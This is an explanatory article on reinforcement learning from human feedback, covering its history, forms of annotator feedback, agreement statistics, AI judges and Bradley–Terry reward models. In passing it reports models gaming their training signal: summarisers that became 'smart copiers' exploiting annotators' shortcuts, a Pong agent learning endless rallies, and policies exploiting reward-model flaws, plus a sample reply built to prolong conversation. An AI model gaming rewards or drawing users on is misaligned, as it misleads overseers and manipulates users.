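# Reinforcement learning from human feedback for user interfaces and human-like text

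## What reinforcement learning from human feedback trains, and how

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine-learning system on people's judgements of its behaviour. In the standard version, people compare examples of what the system does, a second model learns from those comparisons to score new examples, and a training algorithm adjusts the system until its behaviour scores well. Researchers developed the method on video games and simulated robots, then began applying it to language models in 2019. Developers now routinely use it to make chat assistants, and it can also train a user interface that picks its own layout.

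The method suits tasks where people can recognise a good result but cannot write down what makes it good. Someone who sees two versions of a photo library can usually pick the better one within seconds, but would struggle to write a rule that picks the right layout for every folder, screen and purpose. It is similarly hard to write a rule for what makes a text message sound natural. Designers can count clicks instead, but a layout that buries the right photo under three menus also gets many clicks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. An engineer must write the goal in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly captures the task will often produce behaviour that satisfies the formula but isn't what the engineer wanted.

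A system can also learn by copying a human example, which works when a person can do the task, but often a person can't. *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) gives the example of simulated helicopter flight, which takes an expert to demonstrate, while feedback only requires someone who can tell whether the flight went well.

### Policy, state, action and reward

Reinforcement learning describes a task in four terms. The state is the situation in which the system makes a decision, and an action is something it can do in that state. The policy is the system being trained, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. The reward is a number that measures how good an action or a finished piece of work was. The table applies these terms to an interface that shows files as a list or a grid, and to a language model writing a reply. The probabilities in the table are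 invented.

| Term | Interface | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| State | Screen size, type of files, the user's last few actions | The user's message and the reply so far |
| Action | Show a list or show a grid | Add the next word |
| Policy | For photos on a large screen: grid 0.9, list 0.1 | After "sorry to hear": "that" 0.8, "about" 0.1, everything else 0.1 |
| Reward | A number for how well the layout served the user | A number for how good the whole reply was |

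Training changes the probabilities in the policy row so that actions leading to higher reward become more likely.

The two cases differ in scale and timing. A language model chooses from a vocabulary of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, that often exceeds 50,000 (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025, *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*), while the interface has two actions. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) treated every token of a summary as a separate step but gave a reward only for the complete summary, so the reward doesn't show which tokens contributed to it. A layout choice seems simpler, with one decision and one outcome, unless today's layout changes tomorrow's state, as it can when a user has learned where a button is and is slower after it moves.

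### The pipeline

A language model starts as a base model, trained only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. All later training is called post-training. A base model writes fluently but has no particular tendency to follow instructions. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, because web pages often do.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. People write good responses to a set of prompts, and training makes the model more likely to reproduce them. The resulting model can already hold a conversation and is the starting policy for the remaining steps.

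That model then writes several responses to the same prompt, and annotators, people recruited to judge outputs under instructions, pick the one they prefer or rank them all. Their choices are turned into pairs of one chosen and one rejected response. These pairs train a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with its last layer changed to output a single number as a score. Training widens the gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses, using a formula called the Bradley–Terry model.

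In the last stage of training, the policy writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm raises the probability of responses that scored better than expected. A KL penalty discourages the policy from drifting away from the starting model, which helps keep the text coherent. People don't have to judge these responses, so the method needs much less human labeling. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used two million responses in policy training, scored by a reward model that had learned from as few as 5,000 human comparisons.

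Teams can then repeat the process by collecting comparisons of the improved policy's outputs. For the interface, the same steps would start with an existing layout rule, then use examples of designers' choices, and finally use comparisons of finished screens.

### From TAMER to InstructGPT

The use of a learned model in place of a human judge goes back at least to TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which Knox and Stone built at the University of Texas at Austin. Some earlier systems, such as Cobot, a software agent in the online text world LambdaMOO, fed people's approval directly into a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. TAMER instead fitted a model of the trainer's approval. A person watched a program play Tetris and signalled good or bad, and the program placed each piece where the model predicted the most approval. It could keep playing after the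 trainer stopped. With nine trainers, four of them without a computer science background, the program cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game by the third game. The closest program that Knox and Stone found that learned without a trainer took 120 games to reach about 50. However, TAMER's best performance was far below that of other methods, which eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game after thousands of games.

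A year later, *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) added a task in which a simulated car has to rock its way out of a valley. The car acts about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge single actions, so the method spread each feedback signal over the car's actions from a fraction of a second before. Knox and Stone also suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, so that the same behavior would earn less approval later, but they had not tested this.

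Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, scaled the approach up to deep neural networks and replaced the good-or-bad signal with comparisons. A contractor watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one, typically in three to five seconds. The reward model learned from these choices while the policy trained against it. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 comparisons per task nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with access to the true reward. With 5,500 comparisons per game, the agents improved substantially on most of the seven Atari games tested, but with real human feedback they never got past the first level of Qbert. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environments.

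The robot results with human judges are thin evidence because they rest on a single run per task. In a more telling demonstration, a simulated robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. This behaviour had no obvious formula and no true reward to compare against. The team also found that feedback had to continue during training. When they gathered all of it at the start, a Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies.

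Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to text, using a version of the language model GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. 5,000 comparisons were enough to train the model to continue a passage in a positive or vividly descriptive style, and people preferred its text to the untuned model's 86 to 88% of the time. When trained to summarise with 60,000 comparisons, however, the models became "smart copiers" that copied whole sentences from the source. Annotators preferred these summaries to ones that people had written, though not to the first three sentences of the source. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some annotators checked for copying as a shortcut to judging accuracy.

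Stiennon and colleagues' remedy was largely to work more closely with annotators, who got detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular comments on their judgements. They collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Annotators preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this feedback to the post authors' own summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate the authors' summaries. Part of the gain came from length, since the feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries. Controlling for length reduced the preference for their summaries over the post authors' by about 5 percentage points, but annotators still preferred those of a larger feedback-trained model about 65% of the time.

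InstructGPT extended the method from single tasks to almost anything a customer might type. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model in 2020, and a team of about 40 contractors. The contractors wrote responses to about 13,000 prompts for the SFT data. The reward model was trained on 33,000 prompts, each with four to nine responses ranked by a contractor. Policy training used another 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out OpenAI's models on its website.

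On prompts from customers whose prompts were not in the training data, annotators preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time (±3 points), and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a well-chosen prompt containing examples. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-size GPT-3. Many of the annotators had also supplied the training data, which might have biased the result, but a separate group who had supplied none preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Ouyang and colleagues stressed that the model learned the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the contractors and the researchers who instructed them. The contractors also had to guess what the writer of each prompt wanted from the prompt alone.

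### What counts as RLHF

Some widely used methods train on human preferences without using reinforcement learning in the strict sense. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), for example, trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Srivastava and Aggarwal still cover DPO among reinforcement learning techniques, and people often say RLHF when they mean any training on human preferences. The label fit loosely even in early work. Knox and Stone wrote that TAMER should not count as a reinforcement learning algorithm, because it picks the action with the highest predicted immediate approval and does not plan for later reward. They assumed the human trainer had already considered the consequences.

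Other related methods change the source of the reward. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback replaces or supplements human annotators' evaluations with those of another model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a program to check the answer, which suits mathematics and code. There is no such test for whether a reply sounds natural, so training for that must draw at some stage on people's judgements or examples of their writing.

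### Preferred, engaging and human-like

A reward model can only learn what the feedback measures. For written replies, it is easy to confuse text that people prefer, text that keeps them engaged and text that resembles human writing.

An annotator told to reward helpfulness would probably favour a reply like "I'm sorry, three in a month is rough. If you got as far as an interview, it's worth asking for feedback, and I can look over your CV if that would help." It is kind, useful and properly punctuated.

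A reply written to prolong the conversation might read, "Three in a month usually means one specific thing is going wrong. Want to guess what it is?" This encourages the user to reply whether or not there is one specific cause.

A friend would more likely type "oh no, the leeds one?? so sorry". That reply contains no advice and would probably lose a side-by-side comparison with the offer to look over the CV. It also implies a shared history that the assistant may not have.

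With interfaces, too, what people say they prefer, how they behave and what a human designer would choose can differ. People may say they prefer the list but spend longer scrolling through the grid, and a designer might have chosen neither.

The summarisation experiments show that the text people prefer is not always the text that most resembles human writing. Annotators preferred model summaries to those written by the people who wrote the posts, so a closer match to the human text would have made the summaries worse by the annotators' standard. Stiennon and colleagues had expected something like this, because training a model to imitate human text treats an invented fact and an unusual synonym as the same sort of error, and rewards the model for reproducing poor human writing along with the good.

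When Ziegler and colleagues let the policy move further from the original language model, it earned a higher reward but wrote less natural text. That experiment used an automatic sentiment scorer instead of human judges, so it is better evidence of how optimizing for a reward affects text than of what people prefer. InstructGPT still sometimes gave long, hedging answers to simple questions, which few people would do in a text message.

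None of these studies measures engagement. Annotators read a response, rank it and move on to the next prompt. Only the behaviour of actual users over time shows whether people write back or open the product again the next day.

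## Choosing a form of feedback and collecting it

An annotator who reads two replies to the rejected job applicant can pick the better one, score each reply, label one as presumptuous, underline the phrase that sounds false, explain the problem, fix it, or write a new reply. These forms of feedback differ in how much work they take and what a system can learn from them.

| Form | Effort for the judge | What it provides | Typical error |
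|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Low for short outputs, higher for long ones | Which output is better, but not why | Choosing by an easy cue such as length |
| Rating | Low, but needs a steady scale | Rough quality of a single output | People use the scale differently |
| Attribute label | Low per label | Whether one named quality is present | People understand the name differently |
| Marked region | Moderate | Where the problem is | Marking a symptom and missing its cause |
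| Written comment | Moderate to high | A reason, which still needs interpreting | The stated reason isn't what drove the choice |
| Edit or rewrite | High | A better version and the exact changes | Fixing the wording of a bad idea |
| Demonstration | Highest | A complete example | The example is only as good as its author |

Comparisons are quick, and people don't have to agree on what a score of 7 means. Comparisons also pick up differences that ratings miss. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators compared pairs of responses that already had helpfulness scores on a five-point scale. In 45.5% of the pairs with equal scores, annotators still consistently preferred one response. However, a comparison doesn't record whether both replies were bad or both were excellent. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes a process that avoids this problem by having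 annotators score each answer alone for factual grounding, safety and format, then compare answers side by side.

Ranking several responses at once yields more comparisons for the same amount of reading. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank up to nine responses at a time, which gives up to 36 pairs. These pairs share responses, so they hold less information than 36 separate comparisons. The annotators also rated each response from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether it made up facts. The team dropped an earlier question about whether a response was potentially harmful because answering it required too much speculation about how someone would use the text.

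Some attributes are much harder to judge than others. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts judged emotional support written by language models. Their agreement, measured by kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.80 on how far a reply soothed the user but only 0.40 on how far it endorsed the user. The second figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.64.

Comments explain why an annotator chose one output over another. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) asked annotators to justify each choice in 10 to 50 words. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) collected explanations for 44% of its comparisons and audited the explanations to catch careless work. A standard reward model learns only from the choices, so using the comments in training takes an extra step.

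An edit shows exactly which words the judge objected to, and the original and edited versions form a preference pair. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) notes that this works only when the two versions are similar. If the reply to the applicant needs a different approach, a demonstration is more useful. For a screen layout, the judge can mark a region instead. The system in *Integrating Human Feedback into a Reinforcement Learning-Based Framework for Adaptive User Interfaces* (Gaspar-Figueiredo, Abrahão and Fernández-Diego, 2025) accepts visual feedback, among other formats.

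### Who judges, and under what instructions

Ouyang and colleagues picked their contractors with a screening test. Wang and colleagues used more than 6,400 annotators and required a relevant degree for science questions, software experience for code and fluency for other languages. The company that supplies the annotators may also matter. Scale AI's annotators tended to give strong verdicts, while Translated's, who handled the multilingual prompts, more often called a response only slightly better. Wang and colleagues suspect that the companies trained people differently, but the multilingual prompts may also have been easier, leaving less difference between responses.

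The intended users know their own preferences, which anyone else giving feedback would have to guess. An earlier version of Gaspar-Figueiredo and colleagues' system used one preference model for everyone, trained on the experimenter's feedback, and the gains in satisfaction and engagement were not statistically significant. They then trained a separate model for each user on that user's own feedback. Users of a live product can supply huge numbers of comparisons, but *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that nobody controls the quality of their answers.

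Instructions determine which qualities annotators prioritize. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to put helpfulness first when judging training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Annotators can also interpret the same word differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another practical. Each can apply their own meaning consistently, so asking them again won't reveal the problem. For human-like text, "Which reply is better?" and "Which reply would a friend send?" could easily lead annotators to choose different replies from the same pair.

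In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested how far they could shift people's answers. Participants compared clips of a vehicle that lost a point for each move and gained points for collecting coins and reaching a goal. One clip might earn more points while the other showed better decisions that would earn points after it ended, so the better clip depended on whether people judged by points or by decisions. When the researchers displayed the relevant calculations or trained people to use one of these standards, the answers closely followed it. Rewording the question had a significant effect only in some settings. In a follow-up, people trained on one task were asked to apply the standard to another. This failed for one of the standards, possibly because it was too tiring.

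This kind of training can make answers easier for a reward model to learn from, but the answers then partly reflect the training.

### What agreement between annotators means

InstructGPT's training annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points). A separate group that had not taken the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time (±1.3). In Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation work, even the researchers agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

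If each pair has one correct answer, this figure gives an estimate of how accurate the annotators are. Suppose each annotator independently picks the correct response with probability p. Two annotators agree when both are right, which has probability p², or when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)². With 73% agreement:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73

p = (1 + √0.46) / 2 ≈ 0.84

Each annotator is therefore right about 84% of the time, and a majority vote of three would be right about 93% of the time. But very different groups of people can also produce 73% agreement, so that figure is less reassuring than these accuracies make it sound. The groups in this table are invented.

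| What is happening | Two people agree | One person repeats their own answer | What more annotators would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer, and each person finds it 84% of the time | 73% | 73% | A more accurate answer |
| Fixed tastes, with 84% of people preferring one style and 16% the other | 73% | 100% | A better estimate of the majority's taste |
| A clear winner in 46% of pairs, and random choices in the rest because nobody has a preference | 73% | 73% | Nothing for the pairs without a winner |

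If annotators disagree because each has fixed tastes, none of them has made an error. A majority vote would still discard the 16% who want something else, and a reward model trained on the result would score their preferred option lower. The calculation also fails if people share a bias. Two annotators who always pick the longer reply will agree every time, whether or not that reply is better.

Asking the same person twice helps show how much of their answer reflects stable taste. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons after three days and picked the same side in 68.0% of 75 cases. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other at least as often. People repeated 73.9% of the choices where they had first called a response much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, the overall figure could be off by about 11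 points either way. The task, judging how a model uses its memory of a user, may also be unusually difficult.

Ghafouri and colleagues found instability in larger data sets. They compared pairs of similar items that the same person had scored out of 100, and counted a gap of at least 15 points as inconsistent. They found inconsistent scores in 20% of pairs in PRISM, a data set of scores for chatbot responses, and 36% in PluriHarms, a data set of ratings of how harmful prompts are. One person scored the same stock reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the "Hello" scores reflect no preference, while the Kanye West scores reflect a preference formed on the spot, which still holds some information.

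Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. The new verdicts aren't necessarily better, because the more consistent annotators also gave higher harm ratings, and someone who rates almost everything near 100 will look consistent whatever they think. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this filtering would improve a reward model.

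There is also strong evidence of real differences in taste. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, who chose between responses that reflected different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. Preferences varied widely within every country. Zhang and colleagues then built a data set that includes 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators each, so researchers can see how annotators split on a given prompt instead of only which response won.

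Recent agreement figures range widely, partly because studies measure different things. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement between people on 300 pairs, with ties allowed. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three people judged each pair of replies in conversations about dementia care and reached a kappa of 0.52, or 0.78 on pairs with an easier choice. Kappa is the observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement. With two equally popular options, chance agreement is 50%, so InstructGPT's 73% would be a kappa of 0.46, only modestly below the 0.52 for dementia care.

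Wang and colleagues report agreement of 0.89, using a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily. But they collected three to five judgements per pair, kept the three that agreed most and dropped the pair if those still differed too much. The figure therefore overstates how often people agreed before this filtering. Filtering can remove careless answers, but for a question like whether a reply sounds warm or cloying, it could also remove the cases where taste matters most.

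### Using an AI model as the judge

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a judge model reads the developers' written principles, the prompt and two responses, then picks one of the responses. In Constitutional AI, a related method, a model criticises and revises its own responses according to written principles. Srivastava and Aggarwal write that AI feedback greatly reduces annotation costs with comparable performance, and that Constitutional AI works particularly well for making models less harmful.

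AI judges often agree with people about as much as people agree with each other, or more. TaP reports agreement of up to 90.33% between AI judges and people, and above 90% between AI judges. In the dementia-care study, AI labels matched the majority of three people 81.3% of the time. But it is easier to agree with a majority than with one person, because voting removes some individual errors. In the one-correct-answer example above, an annotator who agrees with another individual 73% of the time would agree with a majority of three others about 79% of the time. AI judges could also agree with each other because they make the same errors.

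AI judges match people least well where people disagree among themselves. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had 13 models sort texts into categories. In the studies where human coders were more reliable, agreement between the models and a human coder fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones. Sorting texts differs from judging preferences, but *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) found a similar weakness in subjective comparisons. AI judges agreed with each other 78% of the time, but kappa was only 0.39, so much of that agreement could have come from chance.

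An AI judge may also pick a winner when a person would decline to. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), when both responses contained invented facts, the AI judge picked a winner 87% of the time, compared with 53% for people. Wang and colleagues warn that GPT-4, which supplied the labels for some earlier data sets, prefers its own responses and those of models trained to write like it. GPT-4 is an old model, but a judge with this bias would be a poor choice for making text sound less like a chatbot.

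### How the annotation screen changes answers

The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the design of feedback interfaces "more of an art than a science", because there is little research on the effects of small changes. The effect of response order is one of the easier ones to measure. HelpSteer2-Preference found a 5.1% difference in favour of the response that annotators saw second, although stronger models may have written more of those responses. PARIKSHA repeated 10% of its comparisons with the order reversed, and people were over 90% consistent on average.

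AI judges vary more in how much the order of responses affects them. PARIKSHA's AI judge was also over 90% consistent, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first response on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which could easily be chance. *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (2025) randomised the placement of its side-by-side reports. This stops an order effect from favouring one model overall, but individual judgements can still be wrong.

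Long responses are harder to compare because the reader has to remember one while reading the other. Shi and colleagues built an interface that splits each response into individual claims, fades the less relevant ones and draws lines between similar ones. In a test with 160 crowdworkers, accuracy rose from 61.6% with an ordinary side-by-side display to 66.3% with the new interface, but each answer took 18 seconds longer on average. The gain was larger, at 6.4 points, among people who were not fully certain of their answers.

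"Accuracy" here means matching the label in an older data set from Anthropic. Zhang and colleagues list that data set as having one annotator per prompt, so the test probably measured agreement with one earlier crowdworker's choice. The test also used only ten comparisons. Shi and colleagues say the design suits factual or practical answers but is a poor fit for judging the tone or style of a whole text. A reply that sounds like a friend could stop sounding that way once the screen splits it into claims.

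Other designs show more than two outputs at once. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tested a screen on which experts compared groups of simulated behaviours. Each expert spent 21 minutes with this screen and 21 minutes comparing ordinary pairs. Experts could give more preferences in the same time with the group screen.

People can't express a preference for a kind of response they aren't shown, however good the interface is. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith and others a secular one, but if the model writes only secular replies, the comparisons can't show this. With ordinary sampling, a set of four responses included one with traditional values 15% of the time on average. This rose to 60% when the researchers asked a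 model to write four responses together that represented diverse values.

They then trained models on preferences for particular values, using an AI judge instead of people. With ordinary sampling, the fine-tuned models did little better than chance against the original model, but with the more varied responses they won about 70 to 90% of comparisons. A project on human-like text would have the same problem if every candidate were a polished paragraph, because annotators could never choose a reply like "oh no, the leeds one??".

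## Fitting a reward model and testing it

A comparison records which of two replies someone preferred, but policy training needs a score for each reply. The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

### From choices to scores

The model gives each response a positive strength and assumes that the probability of A beating B is A's share of their combined strength. If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, people choose A three times in four. A neural network can output negative numbers, so the model writes strength as e^r, which is always positive, and treats r as the reward:

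P(A beats B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

Dividing the top and bottom by e^(r_A) gives:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training looks for the rewards that make the annotators' actual choices most probable. It does this by lowering a loss, which for each pair is:

loss = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

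Suppose the reward model scores the offer to look over the applicant's CV at 2 and the reply "oh no, the leeds one??" at 1. The gap is 1, so the model predicts that annotators will choose the offer 73.1% of the time. The loss is −ln 0.731 = 0.313 if the annotator chose the offer and −ln 0.269 = 1.313 if the annotator chose the other reply.

| Gap in reward | Predicted chance that the higher-scored reply wins | Loss if it won | Loss if it lost |
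|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 1.313 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 2.127 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 4.018 |

The two losses differ by exactly the gap, so a label reversed by carelessness adds the most loss where the model is most confident. At a gap of 4, one reversed label adds as much loss as more than 200 correct ones.

Each label also pushes the gap up or down. At a gap of 1, a label that agrees with the model widens the gap with a force of 0.269, and one that disagrees narrows it with a force of 0.731. These forces balance when 73.1% of the labels agree, so the fitted gap corresponds to the share of people who chose each reply.

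Adding 10 to both rewards changes neither the probability nor the loss, so the data determine only the difference between the two rewards. Both replies in a pair answer the same prompt, so the added constant could differ for every prompt. If a reply to one prompt scores 5 and a reply to another scores 3, the scores therefore don't show that the first reply is better.

This causes trouble when developers look for prompts that a chat model handles badly, which they commonly do by finding the lowest average rewards. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team found low average rewards to be an unreliable guide, because the scores often tracked the length of a reply or the number of turns in the conversation instead of the difficulty of the prompt. They also looked for prompts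 where the scores of different replies varied widely, which only requires comparing scores within a prompt.

The formula also assumes that preferences fit on a single scale. If A scores 1 point higher than B, and B scores 1 point higher than C, then A scores 2 points higher than C, and the formula predicts that people will choose A over C 88.1% of the time. Real preferences can be circular, which no set of scores can represent. For example, people might prefer A to B for its warmth, B to C for its brevity, and C to A for its accuracy.

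The starting model and the data also make a large difference. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, trained reward models from several language models on two collections of preference pairs. For every starting model, training on both collections worked better than training on either alone. On mathematics, reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 beat ones built on a Llama model ten times larger. Developers usually train on the data only once to avoid overfitting, but eight of the 18 best reward models were trained on it twice.

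### Scoring one reply, comparing two or reasoning first

The reward model described so far takes one response and outputs one number. Other designs take two responses together, or generate a written assessment before outputting a judgment.

| Design | What it reads | What it outputs | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | One response | A score | Policy training, or picking the best of many responses |
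| Pairwise model | Two responses | The probability that one is better | Comparing two versions of a model |
| Generative model | One or more responses, often with a written rubric | An assessment, then a score or choice | Answers that need checking, or criteria that change often |

Scalar models suit policy training because they are fast and the algorithm needs a score for every response. Scoring 16 responses takes 16 runs of a scalar model, but comparing every pair takes 120 runs of a pairwise model.

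A pairwise model can notice small differences between two replies. Nie and colleagues trained pairwise and scalar reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, the pairwise models matched the annotators 72 to 73% of the time, compared with about 71% for the scalar models. The team used scalar scores to train the chat model, then used both kinds of reward model to check whether a new version beat the old one. Adding the pairwise model to this check makes it harder for a version to win by exploiting a flaw in the scalar model, although two reward models trained on the same choices may well share some flaws.

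*Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of the field, points out that any capable language model can act as a generative reward model. Developers can give it a rubric and change the criteria without collecting new comparisons. For the rejected applicant, a rubric might reward a reply that mentions the interview and penalise unsolicited advice.

*Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tests judges that receive a prompt and four shuffled responses, with or without a "skill", a written guide to evaluating responses. It uses 500 cases to develop the skills and keeps the rest for testing. It also sorts the failures of rubric-based judging by type, with a separate category for errors the rubric didn't cause. That category is useful because rewriting the rubric won't help a judge that can't follow the mathematics.

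Malik and colleagues' results suggest that the best design depends on the task. Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters, averaged 84.1% on their benchmark, while the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 79.5%. Gemini scored higher on mathematics (89.8% against 77.6%) but lower on detecting off-topic replies (80.5% against 98.4%). Gemini 2.5 Pro is several generations old, so a current model could well do better, but it would still cost far more to run on the millions of responses that policy training can involve.

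A more basic limit of rubrics for human-like text is that they can only cover the parts of a natural style that someone has managed to explain.

### One reward for people who disagree

Suppose 60% of people prefer reply A and 40% prefer reply B, and each person's taste is fixed. With d as the gap in reward, the average loss is:

−0.6 ln σ(d) − 0.4 ln σ(−d)

This is lowest when σ(d) = 0.6, which gives d = ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. Collecting more comparisons only makes the estimate of 0.41 more precise. The gap would be the same if everyone slightly preferred A and chose it 60% of the time, so the reward doesn't show whether a minority exists.

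A policy that maximises this reward gives A to everyone, which suits 60% of users. Giving A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, at random, would match the user's taste only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. To do better than 60%, the policy needs information about the user.

A user-conditioned reward model adds that information, written as z:

P(A beats B for this user) = σ(r(A, z) − r(B, z))

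The simplest z is an account number, but this gives the model no information about someone new. In *Capturing Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) instead learn one set of features for everyone and give each person their own weights on those features. The numbers below are invented.

| | Warmth | Practical help | Informality | Reward for a user with weights 1, 1, 0 | Reward for a user with weights 1, 0, 1 |
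|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer to look over the CV | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| "oh no, the leeds one??" | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

For a new user, the system only has to estimate the weights, which takes far less feedback than training a new reward model. The model learns the features during training, and they may not match qualities people have names for. Barreto and colleagues found that the benefit grew with the number of people giving feedback and with how much their preferences differed.

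Other systems put a few examples of the user's choices, or a description of the user, into a language model's input. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu et al., 2026) trains a model on synthetic preferences to infer a user's reward function from a few labels. *P-GenRM* (Zhang et al., 2026), a personalised generative reward model, improved on earlier results by about 2.3% on average, and by roughly 3% more with extra computation during judging.

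Preference Learning Using Summarization (PLUS) describes each user in plain text. *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025) trains two models together. One reads a user's past conversations and writes a short summary, and the other is a reward model that reads the summary along with each response. The summariser's reward is the log of the probability that the reward model gave to the user's actual choice, so a summary scores well if it helps predict what the user will pick, regardless of how well it reads. Training alternates between the two models so that each adapts to the other.

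In one test, half of the simulated users liked to talk about cats and half about dogs. Before training, one summary described a user who "prefers short, factual information", which doesn't indicate whether the user would rather talk about cats or dogs. After training, a summary described the user as interested in cats.

| Users | Shared reward model | PLUS | Reward model given the user's preferences |
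|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, prefer cats or dogs | 44.2% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Simulated, prefer helpfulness or honesty | 58.1% | 69.4% | 69.1% |
| Simulated, prefer some mix of four qualities | 53.5% | 62.1% | 70.6% |
| Real people, from the PRISM data set | 59.8% | 62.9% | 62.6% |

The figures show how often each model predicted the user's choice. On the cats-and-dogs test, PLUS reached 100%, but so did a reward model that read the user's past choices directly. PLUS did better when the topic changed. On users who preferred birds or rabbits, which neither model had seen in training, it scored 93.7%, compared with 72.5% for the other model.

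The PRISM result is the best guide to real use, and the gain there is only 3.1 points. That gain is for new conversations with people whose earlier conversations were in the training data. PLUS and the other personalised reward models did poorly on people not in that data. Using what people said they wanted in a survey (the last PRISM column) helped no more than the summaries did. The inconsistent scores that Ghafouri and colleagues found in PRISM may be part of the problem.

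Nam and colleagues also gave the summaries to GPT-4o, and its replies to new users then beat its ordinary replies 72% of the time when scored by a reward model trained on users' survey answers. No person compared the replies. When GPT-4o predicted which of two responses a new user had chosen, the summaries raised its accuracy from 65.9% to 72.1%, but they made no difference to the accuracy of the newer GPT-4.1.

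Some of the personalised replies would also fail as human-like text. One included the phrase "Given the importance you place on safety and constructive advice", which a friend would be unlikely to say. Users could read text summaries and correct any mistakes, which they couldn't do with a list of numbers. But the summaries can contain private information, which Nam and colleagues recommend removing before training.

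### Testing on held-out pairs and benchmarks

The basic test of a reward model is to set aside some pairs during training and count how often the model scores the chosen response higher. The result depends heavily on who labelled the pairs. If each annotator picks the correct answer 84% of the time, as in the earlier calculation, even a perfect reward model would match only 84% of their individual choices.

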